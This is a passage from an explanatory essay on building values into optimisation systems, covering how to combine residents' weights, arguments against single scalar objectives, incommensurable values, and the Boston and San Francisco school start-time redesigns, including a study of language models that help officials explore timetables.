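Suppose the chain serves two districts, and residents weight each household woken at $8 in one and $30 in the other. By the scores above, the $8 district should get A and the $30 district should get D. But if the designer averages the weights to $19, both districts get B, which neither would have chosen. By its own weight, the $8 district is $56 a night worse off than with A, and the $30 district is $110 a night worse off than with D.

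If lorries can follow a different plan in each district, the designer doesn't need to average the districts' weights, but should still check that a lower weight doesn't just reflect lower incomes.

If both districts have to share one plan, there is a good case for B. It has the lowest total score when each district uses its own weight, and it minimizes the larger of the two districts' losses. But it still wakes one household nine nights a month, so a reasonable compromise between districts can be quite unfair to some of the people living in them.

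Running A and D on alternate nights is also worth considering. It wakes about as many households as B on average and costs $100 a night more, but it wakes no household more than about three nights a month, and each district gets the plan it wants half the time.

#### What averaging does to minorities

Averaging also gives districts a reason to exaggerate. If the $30 district claims a weight of $40, the average rises to $24 and both districts get D. The other district can then claim not to mind noise at all, which brings the average down to $20 and restores B.

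*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) mathematically examines other researchers' proposal to program self-driving cars by averaging the weights of everyone who answered the Moral Machine's dilemmas. It assumes a majority and a minority, with identical weights within each group. One can draw a set of weights as an arrow whose direction shows how much each value matters relative to the others. Averaging the weights produces an arrow between the two groups' arrows, and only its direction affects which option wins.

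They found that even if everyone answers honestly, the minority wins less than its share of the disputes, and it does worst when the disagreement is greatest. By their geometry, a minority of 30% wins about 26% of disputed cases if its arrow is at right angles to the majority's. It wins only about 13% if the arrows are 150 degrees apart, so that the groups want nearly opposite things, because its arrow then mostly shortens the majority's and hardly turns it.

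Strategic answers make this worse, because the majority can always shift its reported weights to cancel the minority's influence. Sometimes the two groups never settle on fixed answers, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute.

Feffer and colleagues greatly simplified the problem by assuming that each group is unanimous and that dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, but their result is still a warning for anyone who pools survey answers into one set of weights. They discuss using the median instead, which is harder to manipulate. With three districts at $8, $8 and $30, the median stays at $8 however much the third district exaggerates, though that district then never gets its way. Another option is to pick one person at random and follow her weights. A minority of 30% then gets its way in 30% of disputes and nobody has a reason to lie, but a town might not accept a permanent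 decision made by lottery.

A sum can also give a small group too much influence. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls this *fanaticism*, a bias towards minorities with strong opinions. If the second district sincerely reported a weight of $200, the average would be $104 and everyone would get D. Adding the scores also assumes that a dollar of one group's annoyance equals a dollar of the other's, which is hard to justify.

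No method of combining people's weights can correct bad estimates of what each person wants. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), a study based on discussions with people about kidney allocation, makes this point and suggests pairing such discussions with citizens' assemblies. Averaging may cancel random errors, but it keeps any error that most of the individual models share.

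### The case against a single number

All four forms can produce a single ranking of the plans. Kloumann and Tygert (2020), in *An optimizable scalar objective value cannot be objective*, argue that software dealing with people should not rely on a *scalar*, a single number that it tries to maximize or minimize. They exempt simple tasks, such as controlling a robot vacuum cleaner.

One of Kloumann and Tygert's examples is a doctor reading a patient's blood tests. She tries to bring each result into a normal range, and what is normal depends on the patient. For one patient she accepts worse blood pressure to keep insulin at a reasonable level, and for another, at high risk of a stroke, she does the reverse. No fixed set of weights on the test results would reproduce her decisions. A designer could let the weights depend on the patient, but Kloumann and Tygert think it would be hopeless to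 list every circumstance that matters.

They also point out that scores may not be able to represent people's preferences. Suppose a student compares universities two at a time on several criteria and prefers whichever wins on most of them. She may prefer Princeton to Stanford, Stanford to Yale, and Yale to Princeton. No set of scores can fit these preferences, because Princeton's score would have to be higher than itself.

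Another argument comes from statistics. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein showed that someone estimating three or more unrelated quantities can reduce the expected total squared error by making each estimate depend partly on the data for the others. Kloumann and Tygert treat this as a sign that something is wrong with adding unrelated errors together, though many statisticians see it as a useful discovery. It does illustrate a danger, since the total error can fall while the estimate for one street gets worse.

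People's inconsistent preferences don't show that a planner can do without a ranking, because the supermarket has to run one plan tonight. The example of the doctor is much more convincing. With a single weight, a household woken at 11 p.m. counts the same as one woken at 4 a.m., and a healthy student counts the same as a man recovering from surgery. A single weight becomes less useful as the right trade-off depends more on such details.

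As an alternative, Kloumann and Tygert recommend prohibitions and quick responses to problems, much as courts and legislatures work. They argue that boundaries shape results more than anything people optimise within them, and hold up better when people disagree. They make an exception for cases where too many people push at the boundaries, which is awkward for their argument because an optimiser does exactly that. A speed limit works tolerably well partly because many drivers aren't trying to go exactly as fast as the law permits, as an optimiser would.

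### Whether values share a scale

A weighted sum assumes that money and sleep can be measured on one scale. Many philosophers doubt that all values can be. They call two options *incommensurable* when neither is better and they aren't equally good.

There is a simple argument for this. Suppose a resident who knows all the figures can't rank B and D. If the two plans were equally good, making D $20 cheaper would make it the better plan. So if she still can't rank them after that change, they weren't equally good. Philosophers call this the *small improvement argument*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duncan Luce credited an early version in 1958 to Howard Raiffa, who later co-wrote *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*.

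In *Human in the Loop!*, Ruth Chang thinks the options in such cases can be compared but are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Each is better in some respects, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value, like a life in the country and a life in the city. Chang calls these *hard choices* and argues that machines which choose for people should recognise them and ask for human input.

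One objection is that the resident simply doesn't know which plan is better. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) answers with Chang's example of someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet purely for taste. She has tried both and is the authority on what tastes good to her, so she isn't missing any information. Yet adding whipped cream to the pie may not settle her choice. Goodman concludes that no objective function can represent every human choice.

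Others think that "better" is vague, so there may be no exact price at which D becomes better than B, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, in *The case for comparability*, go further and argue that no comparative expression in ordinary language allows incomparability, so for any two things that "good" applies to, one must be at least as good as the other. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), in *In defense of value incomparability*, reply to one set of their arguments, which depends on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good.

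Philosophers are unlikely to settle this soon, but the answer makes some practical difference. If the problem is ignorance, more research could help. If it is vagueness, Chang thinks the town could decide by arbitrarily picking a more precise meaning, or even by tossing a coin. If the plans are on a par, she thinks a coin toss would be the wrong way to decide, unless there is an outside reason for it, such as lack of time.

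#### How a planner could recognise a hard choice

Wang complains that Chang and Goodman don't specify which AI systems they mean or what exactly goes wrong when a system misses a hard choice. He argues that a weighted sum can't identify hard choices, because it gives every plan a number and so ranks every pair. The trade-off curve can't either, because it includes easy choices as well as hard ones. The choice between preventing a genocide and eating a slice of cake is easy, but both can lie on the curve, since each provides something the other doesn't.

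Wang explores using an *ensemble*, meaning several models together. A simple version for the lorries would be to run the planner with every weight that residents consider reasonable, say from $18 to $30, and to rank one plan above another only if it wins at every weight. B beats A and C throughout that range, so the planner can discard them. But B beats D by $94 at a weight of $18, and D beats B by $110 at $30, so the planner leaves the choice between B and D open.

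This reproduces the small improvement argument. If D becomes $50 cheaper, B is still better by $44 at a weight of $18, so the range still doesn't settle the choice. With a single weight, making D a dollar cheaper would break even an exact tie. The range can't show whether the residents are undecided, ignorant or divided, but it does stop the planner from hiding the problem behind a precise figure.

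Someone still has to choose between B and D. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in Oxford's student newspaper, Chang recommends commitment, which means putting oneself behind one option and thereby creating a reason to prefer it. She is now developing this approach in a publicly funded project on AI design, according to *The Parity Model* from Oxford's Faculty of Law. A town needs some commitment whether or not it creates new reasons. A council that couldn't rank B and D might switch from D to B one year, then accept a version of D costing $1,650 the next. Each step would seem reasonable, but the town would end up with its old plan at a higher price.

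### Trades that people refuse

Some people object to the comparison itself. The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined someone offering a person a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would find this insulting, and a higher offer wouldn't help. Raz thought that refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what it takes to have companionship. In his view, someone who takes the money isn't acting irrationally but has chosen a life without that kind of relationship, so he wasn't claiming that companionship is worth more than money.

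Elizabeth Anderson argued similarly that in some cases there is no good reason to compare two things' overall value. If a person can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she thinks about what she owes her mother and her friend, not about which of them is worth more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang replies that people sometimes do have to make the comparisons Anderson thinks pointless, and that Raz's account seems to make incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

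That second reply may not trouble someone designing for a particular place, because local norms are social conventions. If a village by custom allows no lorries on Sunday mornings, offering each household $30 to allow them would miss the point, and might anger people who would have put up with an occasional emergency delivery.

Psychologists have found that merely considering such a trade can anger people. Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2000) told participants about a hospital director deciding whether to spend a million dollars on saving a boy's life or on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy.

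But anger at a trade doesn't show that the trade is wrong, and many hospitals have to make similar decisions. Raz's example also concerns a person's relationship with her spouse, and a supermarket has no such relationship with the people it wakes. If it refused to compare sleep with money, it couldn't choose between A and D. The case for refusing to compare is much stronger where someone has a right, such as a wheelchair user's right to a passable sidewalk, but writing that right as a limit doesn't require anyone to believe that values can't be compared.

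### The exchange rate in every policy

The usual reply to people who reject such comparisons is that their choices imply them anyway. A town that requires D instead of B spends $400 a night to spare 17 households, so it values sparing each one at $23.50 a night or more, while a town that permits B values it at less.

There are good reasons to make the rate explicit. Tammy Tengs and colleagues (1995) compared about 500 ways of saving lives in the United States. Some saved money, while others cost billions of dollars for each year of life saved. No sensible theory of value could justify all of those differences, and moving money from the least cost-effective measures to the most cost-effective would have saved many more people. Nobody could have noticed this without comparing the money spent with the lives saved.

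The reply is too strong, however, if it means that every choice reveals one rate. A town that requires C instead of B pays nearly $36 for each household spared, yet it doesn't require D, which would spare ten more at $15 each. No single weight fits both decisions. The town might think the first few households matter more than the rest, want a firm promise for every night, or have made a mistake. The implied rates are a good starting point for discussing these explanations, but they don't show which one is right.

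An implied rate shows what the town paid, but it isn't a justification because it doesn't show what sleep is worth or whether the people who lost it agreed. Three councillors could vote for B because it is cheap, quiet or easy to run, without any of them believing that a household's sleep is worth between $11 and $23.50.

Planners can separate the choice of a rate from its daily use. Wang describes how Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated policies for sharing donated livers in the United States. If livers travel farther, the sickest patients have a fairer chance wherever they live, but a long journey can damage the organ. One possible rule ranks patients by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Once somebody has set the penalty, the rule ranks every patient whenever a liver becomes available, so nobody has to debate fairness while the organ awaits transplant.

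The researchers simulated hundreds of such policies and recorded their effects on deaths, regional differences, travel and the mix of patients who got transplants. They discarded any policy that another beat on every measure and left the choice among the rest to the policy community. A policy can therefore produce a complete ranking for each liver even if people doubt that fairness and deaths can be measured on the same scale. People face those doubts when they choose the penalty, and they can see the likely results as they do so.

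### Choosing a form

A weighted sum suits a planner that makes many small decisions whose costs and benefits fall on mostly the same people. It counts every improvement, however small, and gives residents a number they can argue about. It is a poor choice when the total could hide a heavy burden on a few people, or when different reasonable weights lead to very different plans.

Limits are better where harm rises steeply past some point, or where people have a right that others shouldn't be able to outvote. They are also the easiest for residents to check, as with Sydney's cap on flights. But the people who set a limit need to revisit it as quieter vehicles become cheaper.

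Strict priority makes sense when nearly everyone agrees on what comes first and many plans satisfy it equally well, as in the kidney exchange. It is dangerous when a tiny gain on the first value can require large losses on all the others. Protecting the worst-off is most convincing when the same few people would otherwise bear the burden night after night and nobody can adequately compensate them. It needs good data about individual households, not just averages.

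Most real systems should probably combine these forms, using a few limits to prevent the worst outcomes and weights to choose among the remaining plans. For the lorries, the town could rule out any plan that wakes a household more than four nights a month and put a weight of $19 on each household woken. The limit excludes B, and D then has the lowest score of the other three plans. Without the limit, B would have the lowest score, so protecting the worst-hit households costs $400 a night. The people who set the limit should see that figure before they decide.

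## Choosing a compromise with the people affected: school timetables in Boston and San Francisco

A school district that sets the start time of every school has more possible timetables than anyone could list, and nearly all of them would make mornings worse for some families. In 2017 Boston's school district had researchers find a timetable by computer, then withdrew it within weeks of announcing it. San Francisco's district worked with two of the same researchers in 2021, and its timetable took effect. The biggest change in method was that San Francisco's officials could search through the possible timetables themselves.

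### How start times affect the number of buses

American school districts stagger their start times so that one bus can serve several schools in a morning. If two schools each need ten buses and both start at 8:15, the district needs twenty. If one starts at 7:30 and the other at 8:30, the same ten buses may serve both, depending on how far the drivers must travel from the first school to pick up the next group of children. Moving one school's start time can therefore change the cost of busing children to several others.

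Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, writes in The Regulatory Review that Boston's school district spent $120 million in 2016 taking nearly 30,000 pupils to about 230 schools on 650 buses. Staff planned the routes by hand. In spring 2017 the district ran a public contest for better software, and a team from MIT won.

*From School Buses to Start Times* (Bertsimas, Delarue and Martin, 2019) describes the winning method. For each school separately, the software assigns pupils to as few stops as walking limits allow and joins the stops into bus trips. It produces several sets of trips for each school, some with fewer buses and some with shorter rides. It then picks one set per school so that as many buses as possible can go on to another school. The best set for one school is often not the best for the district, because a bus on a long trip may finish too late to make a second one.

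With the existing start times, the software's routes needed 530 buses instead of 650. To make the transition smooth, the district took only 50 off the road in the first year, and saved about $5 million. The average ride stayed at around 23 minutes.

Choosing new start times is harder, because nobody can reroute every bus for every possible timetable. The researchers gave each timetable an approximate score instead:

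score = sum of each school's own cost + sum of the costs for each pair of schools

The penalty for a pair of schools reflects how badly their bus trips fit together at the proposed times, including the empty driving between them. A school's own penalty can include anything that depends only on its start time, such as the number of teenagers who would start before 8:00. The district weights these penalties according to its priorities, and the score is their sum.

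The software begins with a starting timetable, picks a few schools at random, and finds the best times for them while the others stay fixed. It repeats this until it finds no further improvement. In tests on invented districts, even changing one school at a time came close to the best result, as long as the software tried several starting points. For Boston, it found a timetable that would need only 450 buses.

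### What Boston asked its families

The old timetable was hard to defend. In 1990 the district had sorted its schools into three groups, starting at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, and had promised to rotate the groups every five years, but it never did. By 2017, 74% of high-school students started before 8:00, although the American Academy of Pediatrics recommends 8:30 or later because puberty delays the body clock. Poorer students were more likely to have the earliest starts.

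Boston Public Schools received survey responses from the parents of about 7,500 students and from about 2,100 staff, and met others in person. But response rates were lower at schools with more disadvantaged students, according to Bertsimas and colleagues, so poorer families had less influence on the results.

Families and staff tended to favour starts between 8:00 and 8:30, but they disagreed widely, even within one school. At Boston Renaissance, an elementary school that started at 7:30, only 17% of parents named that time as their favourite.

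The researchers drew the trade-off curve between satisfying these preferences and saving buses. It was steep, because a bus can't serve two schools that start at the same popular time. They report that each extra point of satisfaction could require dozens more buses and cost tens of millions of dollars. (The second figure looks too high. Taking 50 buses off the road saved about $100,000 for each one, so a few dozen more would cost several million dollars a year.)

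Officials saw that no affordable timetable would give most people what they wanted, so they turned to broader goals on which people already seemed to agree. They aimed to have more high-school students start after 8:00 and fewer elementary pupils finish after 4:00. They also aimed to give priority to schools with many special-education students, put the money saved on buses into classrooms, and do all this equitably. According to The Regulatory Review, administrators told the School Committee, the city's school board, that these goals had taken precedence over others, including "minimizing overall change in the system".

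This was a reasonable response to the survey, but it replaced a question about people's own mornings with principles that few would oppose.

### The plan and its withdrawal

The researchers explored tens of thousands of trade-offs between the district's goals. They found that the district could greatly reduce both early high-school starts and late elementary finishes with few or no extra buses. Under the plan officials chose, the share of high-school students starting before 8:00 a.m. would fall from 74% to 6%, and the share of elementary pupils finishing after 4:00 p.m. would fall from 33% to 15%. Estimates of the money the plan would free for classrooms ranged from $12 million to $18 million.

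In December 2017 the School Committee voted unanimously that future timetables should optimise the district's goals. Families then looked up their own schools in the new timetable. It gave about 85% of schools a new start time, and the median change was an hour. Some elementary schools moved from 9:30 to 7:15. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan, and civil rights groups opposed it. City councillors also complained, according to UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school. The district shelved the timetable two weeks after the vote.

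The health gains had looked as if they had almost no downside because the objective didn't include the disruption of changing the timetable. Families would have had to find new childcare, give up a second job or ask an employer for different hours. If the researchers had included disruption in the trade-off curve, the old timetable might have been on it, since no other plan disrupts people less.

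The goal for elementary schools was also flawed. It counted pupils who finished after 4:00 but not those who finished too early. A six-and-a-half-hour school day that begins at 7:15 ends at 1:45. Under this measure, that counts as just as good as finishing at 3:45, which is absurd to a parent who works until five.

The software could have accounted for disruption without any new mathematics. For each school, it could have multiplied the number of pupils by the minutes their start time moved, and added the result to that school's own term in the objective it was minimizing. Squaring the minutes would have protected the worst-hit families, because a move of two and a quarter hours would then count about five times as much as a move of one hour. Bertsimas and colleagues say that their framework can represent the protesting families' concerns, and that the district delayed the plan to allow time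 to adjust the weights and limits. The district never put the plan into effect.

### Why families refused it

The district may have given stability too little weight, since it considered stability but set it aside and proposed a timetable that changed nearly everything. This explanation fits the facts well, but the survey had asked people which start times they liked, not how much change they would accept for the sake of teenagers' sleep. It's therefore hard to say how much weight stability should have had, or how much of the health gain would have remained with that weight.

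Ellen Goodman puts more blame on how officials presented the plan. She writes in The Regulatory Review that they asked people in the abstract what they wanted from school buses and start times, but gave them almost no contact with the model and no chance to adjust it. The contest rules had required only software, not a way for the public to question it. *Let's Have a Conversation* (Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin, 2026) also attributes the failure to people feeling excluded. Martin worked on the Boston timetable, so he knows the case well, though the explanation also places no blame on the mathematics.

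The algorithm had done what officials asked, as Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch and Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, pointed out in the Boston Globe on the day the district withdrew the plan. But newspapers reported that it had "flopped".

A better explanation would probably have helped with parents who suspected that the timetable was unfair or careless. But a mother whose child now got out of school three hours before she finished work could have understood the model and still signed the petition.

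The speed of the change made this worse. Earlier that year, Boston's school district had adopted bus-routing software from the same researchers. It removed 50 buses when the software could have removed 120, but it showed no such caution with the timetable. The comparison has limits, because average ride times stayed the same under the new bus routes, so most families had much less to object to.

Any change to the timetable would have met opposition. Elementary schools in wealthier neighbourhoods tended to start later, and parents who had arranged their lives around those times had a strong reason to defend them. About two-thirds of the city's high-school students stood to gain a start time of 8:00 or later, but people seldom campaign as hard for a benefit they have never had as they do to keep one they have. If a district gives in whenever those who would lose from a change protest loudly,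 it may never correct an unfair timetable.

Still, representatives of the groups the plan was meant to help also denounced it, so the opposition wasn't just wealthy families protecting a privilege. The district had acknowledged in its own equity statement that change might be especially hard on lower-income families. Parents with hourly jobs often can't move their shifts, so a timetable that treats their children more fairly over ten years can still cost the family a wage in the first year.

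Most of what happened therefore seems to result from neglecting disruption, which made the changes larger than necessary and so created many of the losers. Poor explanation then left the district with few defenders. A gentler plan might not have passed, but officials could have found out by publishing one beside the plan they preferred.

Education reformers had sometimes underestimated this kind of conflict. Education Next's *Not So Apolitical, After All* describes a 2011 paper in which the economists Brian Jacob and Jonah Rockoff recommended later high-school starts as one of several managerial improvements that districts were neglecting in favour of "systemic policy changes". A start time determines when thousands of people can go to work, even though it may look like a managerial matter to district officials.

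### Explanation and recourse

Goodman suggests that Boston could have phased the plan in, explained why a model that favours equity and efficiency might cause so much disruption, and told people more clearly what it meant by equity. Explaining equity is difficult because the word has several meanings that lead to different timetables.

Suppose one elementary school starts at 7:30 and another at 9:30, and most families at both would like a time in between. If equity means sharing the unpopular early start, the schools should swap times every few years, which moves everyone by two hours each time. If it means sharing disruption, each school should move by about the same amount, or neither should move. If it means responding to need, the district should find out which families have the least flexible jobs and give their preferences priority. The software can optimize for any of these aims, but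 officials have to specify which one. According to Goodman, Boston's officials never decided which meaning of equity to use.

People also need a way to challenge the result for their own school and perhaps get it changed. Boston's model could have supported this. An analyst can fix one school's start time, run the software again and compare the timetables. If keeping a school at 9:30 takes two more buses, the exception costs about $200,000 a year, based on what Boston saved per bus. This gives parents a specific reason to dispute and lets the School Committee decide whether to pay for the exception.

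Exceptions also carry risks. Bertsimas and colleagues warn that when districts change start times piecemeal, the most vocal and best-connected schools may benefit most. Pricing each exception separately can also be misleading when many schools apply, because the cost of a start time depends on the other schools' times. Ten exceptions that would each cost $200,000 alone could cost much more than $2 million together. A district could address both problems by setting a total budget for exceptions, considering all requests together and publishing its decisions.

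### San Francisco's list of good-enough timetables

San Francisco had a more urgent reason to act. A 2019 California law bars middle schools from starting before 8:00 and high schools before 8:30, and the district had to comply by autumn 2022. Its schools had as many as 18 start times. In December 2020, while pupils were learning online, the district's chief of operations contacted Arthur Delarue, one of the Boston researchers. The district wanted a new timetable ready for reopening in autumn 2021.

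Delarue told UVA Darden that his team now aimed for solutions that were "good enough" and wouldn't wreck the bus budget, rather than "the best". The team used a much simpler estimate of transport costs. Producing one optimised timetable took about 30 minutes in Boston and tens of seconds in San Francisco. At 30 seconds a run, an official can try 120 ideas in an hour instead of two.

The researchers used this speed to build a list of a few thousand good timetables. They put the list in a Google spreadsheet where officials could tick boxes for the conditions they cared about and see the best timetables that met those conditions.

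Such a list lets officials discover what they want as they go. An official might begin by requiring that no elementary school start at 9:30 and find that no affordable timetable remains. She could then allow that start time for a few schools and see how much the cost fell. Because the list includes timetables that score slightly below the best, it can also include compromises that a weighted sum would never select, like the supermarket's Plan C.

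In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Zhen Lian and Sébastien Martin explain the approach with a simple model of two teams. Officials know what matters locally but can't solve the scheduling problem, while researchers can solve it but don't know all the goals. Each team often has to wait for the other. Delarue, Lian and Martin conclude that reducing this dependence matters more than making either team faster. If San Francisco's officials had had to wait a week for each answer, they could have asked about 17 questions between December and April, when the district settled its timetable.

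With three possible start times and 133 schools, there are 3¹³³ timetables, a number with 64 digits. The list contains only a few thousand, picked by a method the researchers chose. If officials add a condition that nobody considered when the list was made, every timetable on it may fail even though a good one exists. The remedy is to run the software again with the new condition, which is another reason it should be fast.

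The final timetable used start times of 7:50, 8:40 and 9:30. Many nearby elementary schools finished at the same time so that their teachers could train together. The district saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. Since the law rules out 7:50 for middle and high schools, the earliest slot had to go to younger children, much as in Boston. But San Francisco's earliest start was 35 minutes later than the 7:15 start that caused anger in Boston. Three schools that combine elementary and middle grades changed a year after the others, according to SFUSD (2022), the district's own account.

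Sources differ on who used the spreadsheet. Drossman and colleagues say that the interactive tools let principals, parents, administrators and transport coordinators explore the options. UVA Darden's account and the summary of "Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision" describe the users as policymakers. If "policymakers" is the more accurate description, San Francisco gave officials more control than Boston had, but not necessarily parents. An official who knows the schools may think of problems a researcher would miss, but still has to guess which changes a family could manage.

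### What San Francisco's parents thought

SFUSD surveyed families and staff in spring 2022, late in the first year of the new timetable. It planned to email each invited person a link that worked only once, which makes it harder for a few angry people to answer repeatedly. The survey would cover which of the three start times people preferred and how well their current one worked, and the district would use the answers to decide whether to make changes starting in 2024–25.

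The survey went only to families and staff at elementary and K–8 schools. It therefore left out high-school students, whose sleep was the reason for the state law, and can't show whether they slept more or liked the change.

"Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision" refers to a survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. *Surprise?* (Patel, 2023), a student's research poster from Georgia Tech, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same survey, but with 6,304 responses. Perhaps 27,000 people were invited. About 23% would then have replied, which fits the response rates Patel reports, from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others.

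Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), slightly above the neutral score of 3. Parents whose school had their first choice of the three start times averaged 4.09, those with their second choice averaged 2.73, and those with their third averaged 1.84, below "somewhat unsatisfied". If everyone falls into one of these groups, the averages imply that between 39% and 63% of respondents got their first choice.

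Average satisfaction also varied by race. It was 3.68 among Pacific Islander respondents, 3.41 among Asian respondents, 3.24 among white respondents, 2.98 among African American respondents and 2.90 among American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents. Some of this variation reflects which schools people attended. When Patel compared people within the same school, Asian respondents and those of two or more races were still more satisfied, but most other racial differences were no longer statistically significant. This suggests that a district could start with the particular schools that have unpopular times. The differences between schools still matter to families, though, and a plan that gives one group more of the schools with unpopular times treats that group worse.

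Patel also found that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute a school's start moved later. Over half an hour that adds up to nearly a point, the difference between "neutral" and "somewhat unsatisfied". The figure doesn't show whether these parents disliked later starts for young children or the disruption of a bigger change, but either would be a good reason to include the size of the change in the objective.

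Patel adjusted the results to match the district's mix of pupils, which raised the average by only 0.01 to 0.04 points, depending on the characteristic used. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on some groups replying more than others, although the adjustment can't correct for unhappy people replying more within each group. Satisfaction was slightly lower at schools with higher response rates, so the families who didn't reply may, if anything, have been happier.

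By April, families had also had eight months to reorganise their mornings, and some may have come to prefer the start time they had. Families who left the district because of the timetable wouldn't have been there to answer.

### How much credit the procedure deserves

San Francisco differed from Boston in much more than its software:

| | Boston, 2017 | San Francisco, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal duty to change start times | No | Yes, by autumn 2022 |
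| Schooling before the change | In person | Online because of the pandemic |
| Time to produce one timetable | About 30 minutes | Tens of seconds |
| Who explored the options | Researchers, for officials | Officials, using a spreadsheet |
| Earliest start proposed | 7:15 | 7:50 |
| Result | Withdrawn | Took effect |

The law may have mattered most, because keeping every school's old time in San Francisco would soon have been illegal. Opponents there had to argue for a different change, whereas Boston's protesters could demand the old timetable back, and they got it. Reopening after a year of online classes also helped, since many parents had to rebuild their childcare and working hours anyway and could plan for a new start time as they did so. Delarue called the reopening a chance to start with a clean slate.

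*Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an editorial in *Management Science*, credits the project with improving stakeholder satisfaction. Patel's figures can't show an improvement because they all date from after the change. They fit the more modest claim, reported by UVA Darden, that a majority of elementary-school parents and staff approved of the change.

The evidence on bus costs is stronger. Many other Californian districts had difficulty coordinating their buses under the same law, according to the California School Boards Association's *Late Start Report 2024*. San Francisco met the law a year early and spent less. But part of the saving probably came from replacing up to 18 start times with three, which would have helped even without much optimisation. In an invented district, Bertsimas and colleagues found that spreading the bus routes evenly over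 three start times required 151 buses, and that optimising which school got which time reduced this to 136.

So the software probably saved San Francisco more money than a simple three-slot timetable would have. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, presents this as a lesson for American schools in general in its press release *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025). But this is only one district, and other cities may have fewer inefficiencies to remove.

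It is harder to judge whether officials' control over the search made the timetable more acceptable. A good test would compare Californian districts that used such a tool with similar ones that didn't, since all of them faced the same law and reopened after the same pandemic. Until someone does this, the case for interactive tools rests mainly on common sense. Officials who can see what they would give up by imposing each condition are less likely to approve a plan whose worst effects surprise them, and making a spreadsheet takes little work compared with dealing with a failed timetable.

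### Discussing a plan with a language model

Whoever designs a spreadsheet still has to guess which options people will want. Drossman and colleagues have tested whether a language model could replace it and let people describe what they want in ordinary words. In one of their examples, a principal says that her families don't want an earlier start and that later would be better. The model has to turn this into a limit or a weight, run the optimisation software and explain the result.

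Testing such a system on real people would be slow, so Drossman and colleagues used other language models to play principals, parents and officials. Each model had a hidden formula for scoring timetables, but it talked like an ordinary person and might not describe its priorities well. The task was a small version of San Francisco's, with ten schools, 5,857 students and three start times, which allow 59,049 possible timetables. The two main goals were to spread students across the start times and to limit changes from the current ones, so the researchers, unlike Boston's planners, counted stability from the beginning.

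The researchers generated nearly 3,500 conversations. In 65% of them, the simulated person ended up with the best possible timetable by its own formula. This fell to 17% when it had to explain everything in a single message, even if it tried to include all the relevant information. The result supports San Francisco's approach, since people may be able to say what matters to them only after they see a proposal.

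The researchers also compared general-purpose chatbots with systems built for the task. The chatbots sometimes tried to list timetables instead of using optimisation software, or wrote code with errors that nobody noticed. The systems with specialised instructions and tools failed less often in these ways and found better timetables in fewer exchanges, though their advantage shrank with newer models. Unnoticed errors are particularly dangerous here because a parent might accept an early start after a chatbot wrongly told her that there was no alternative.

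Using simulated people makes the test easy to repeat, but also easier to pass, because each one had a fixed formula for the system to discover. A real parent might change her mind after talking to a neighbour. Each conversation also served only one person. A system that finds one ideal timetable for a principal and another for a bus coordinator helps by making their disagreement clear, but they still have to agree on a timetable.

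San Francisco has faced that problem in designing school zones. After years of letting families apply to elementary schools across the city, its school board decided in December 2020 to divide the city into zones and let families choose among the schools in theirs, but it didn't draw the boundaries. In *Optimization Meets Participation*, Yahyazadeh Jeloudar, Mentzer and Lo describe how they helped the district look for boundaries to use from the 2026–27 school year.

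The district first listed everything it wanted, including zones with the same racial mix, similar levels of poverty and enough school places. No map met all the conditions. Officials couldn't say beforehand how much imbalance they would tolerate, because that depended on what else they would have to give up. People also disagreed about which conditions to relax.

The researchers therefore worked in rounds. Staff set the conditions, the software looked for maps that met them, and staff relaxed or tightened the conditions after seeing what was possible. The researchers also built a tool that uses language models to connect these steps. As in the timetable project, the people choosing the conditions were mainly district staff.

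Schools in a balanced zone can still be unbalanced, because families there may choose different schools. So the researchers simulated which schools families would pick under each map and where their children would end up. Only the maps with six or seven zones reduced both the number of high-poverty schools and the share of historically underserved students in them. A map with 18 zones put many more children in a school within half a mile of home.

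Yahyazadeh Jeloudar and colleagues can tell the board what each map would probably do, but the board must still choose between integration and a short walk to school. Parents who would lose a nearby school should see these maps while the board can still change them. Boston's parents first saw their new start times after the School Committee had voted.

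## Testing and correcting the system in use

San Francisco needed new school zones to replace a system that had failed. The district adopted that system in 2011 to serve values few people would dispute, but its schools then became more segregated. Only checks after launch can reveal such a failure, because before launch the designers have only assumptions about how people will behave.

### San Francisco's assignment algorithm

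*Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi, 2021) compares the goals in the district's policy documents with parents' experiences. The district wanted a transparent process, fairer access to good schools and a stronger sense of community. Because the city's neighbourhoods are segregated, sending children to the nearest school produces segregated classrooms. The district hoped that letting families rank schools across the city would break this pattern.

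The assignment software uses a mathematically sound method. Economists call it *strategy-proof*, which means that a family can't get a better school by misreporting its preferences. If a child doesn't get into a popular first choice, ranking it first hasn't reduced her chance of getting into her second. Parents can therefore list schools in the order they like them.

But the designers also assumed that parents had preferences about every school, would report them truthfully and would find the procedure easy to understand. Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents, read 128 Reddit posts by 83 people and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. They found that learning about the schools took far more effort than the designers had expected. Parents couldn't predict the results, many distrusted the process, and many tried to game it, which could only hurt them. A mother who leaves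 her favourite school off the list because she thinks her child won't get in, for example, gives up any chance of a place there.

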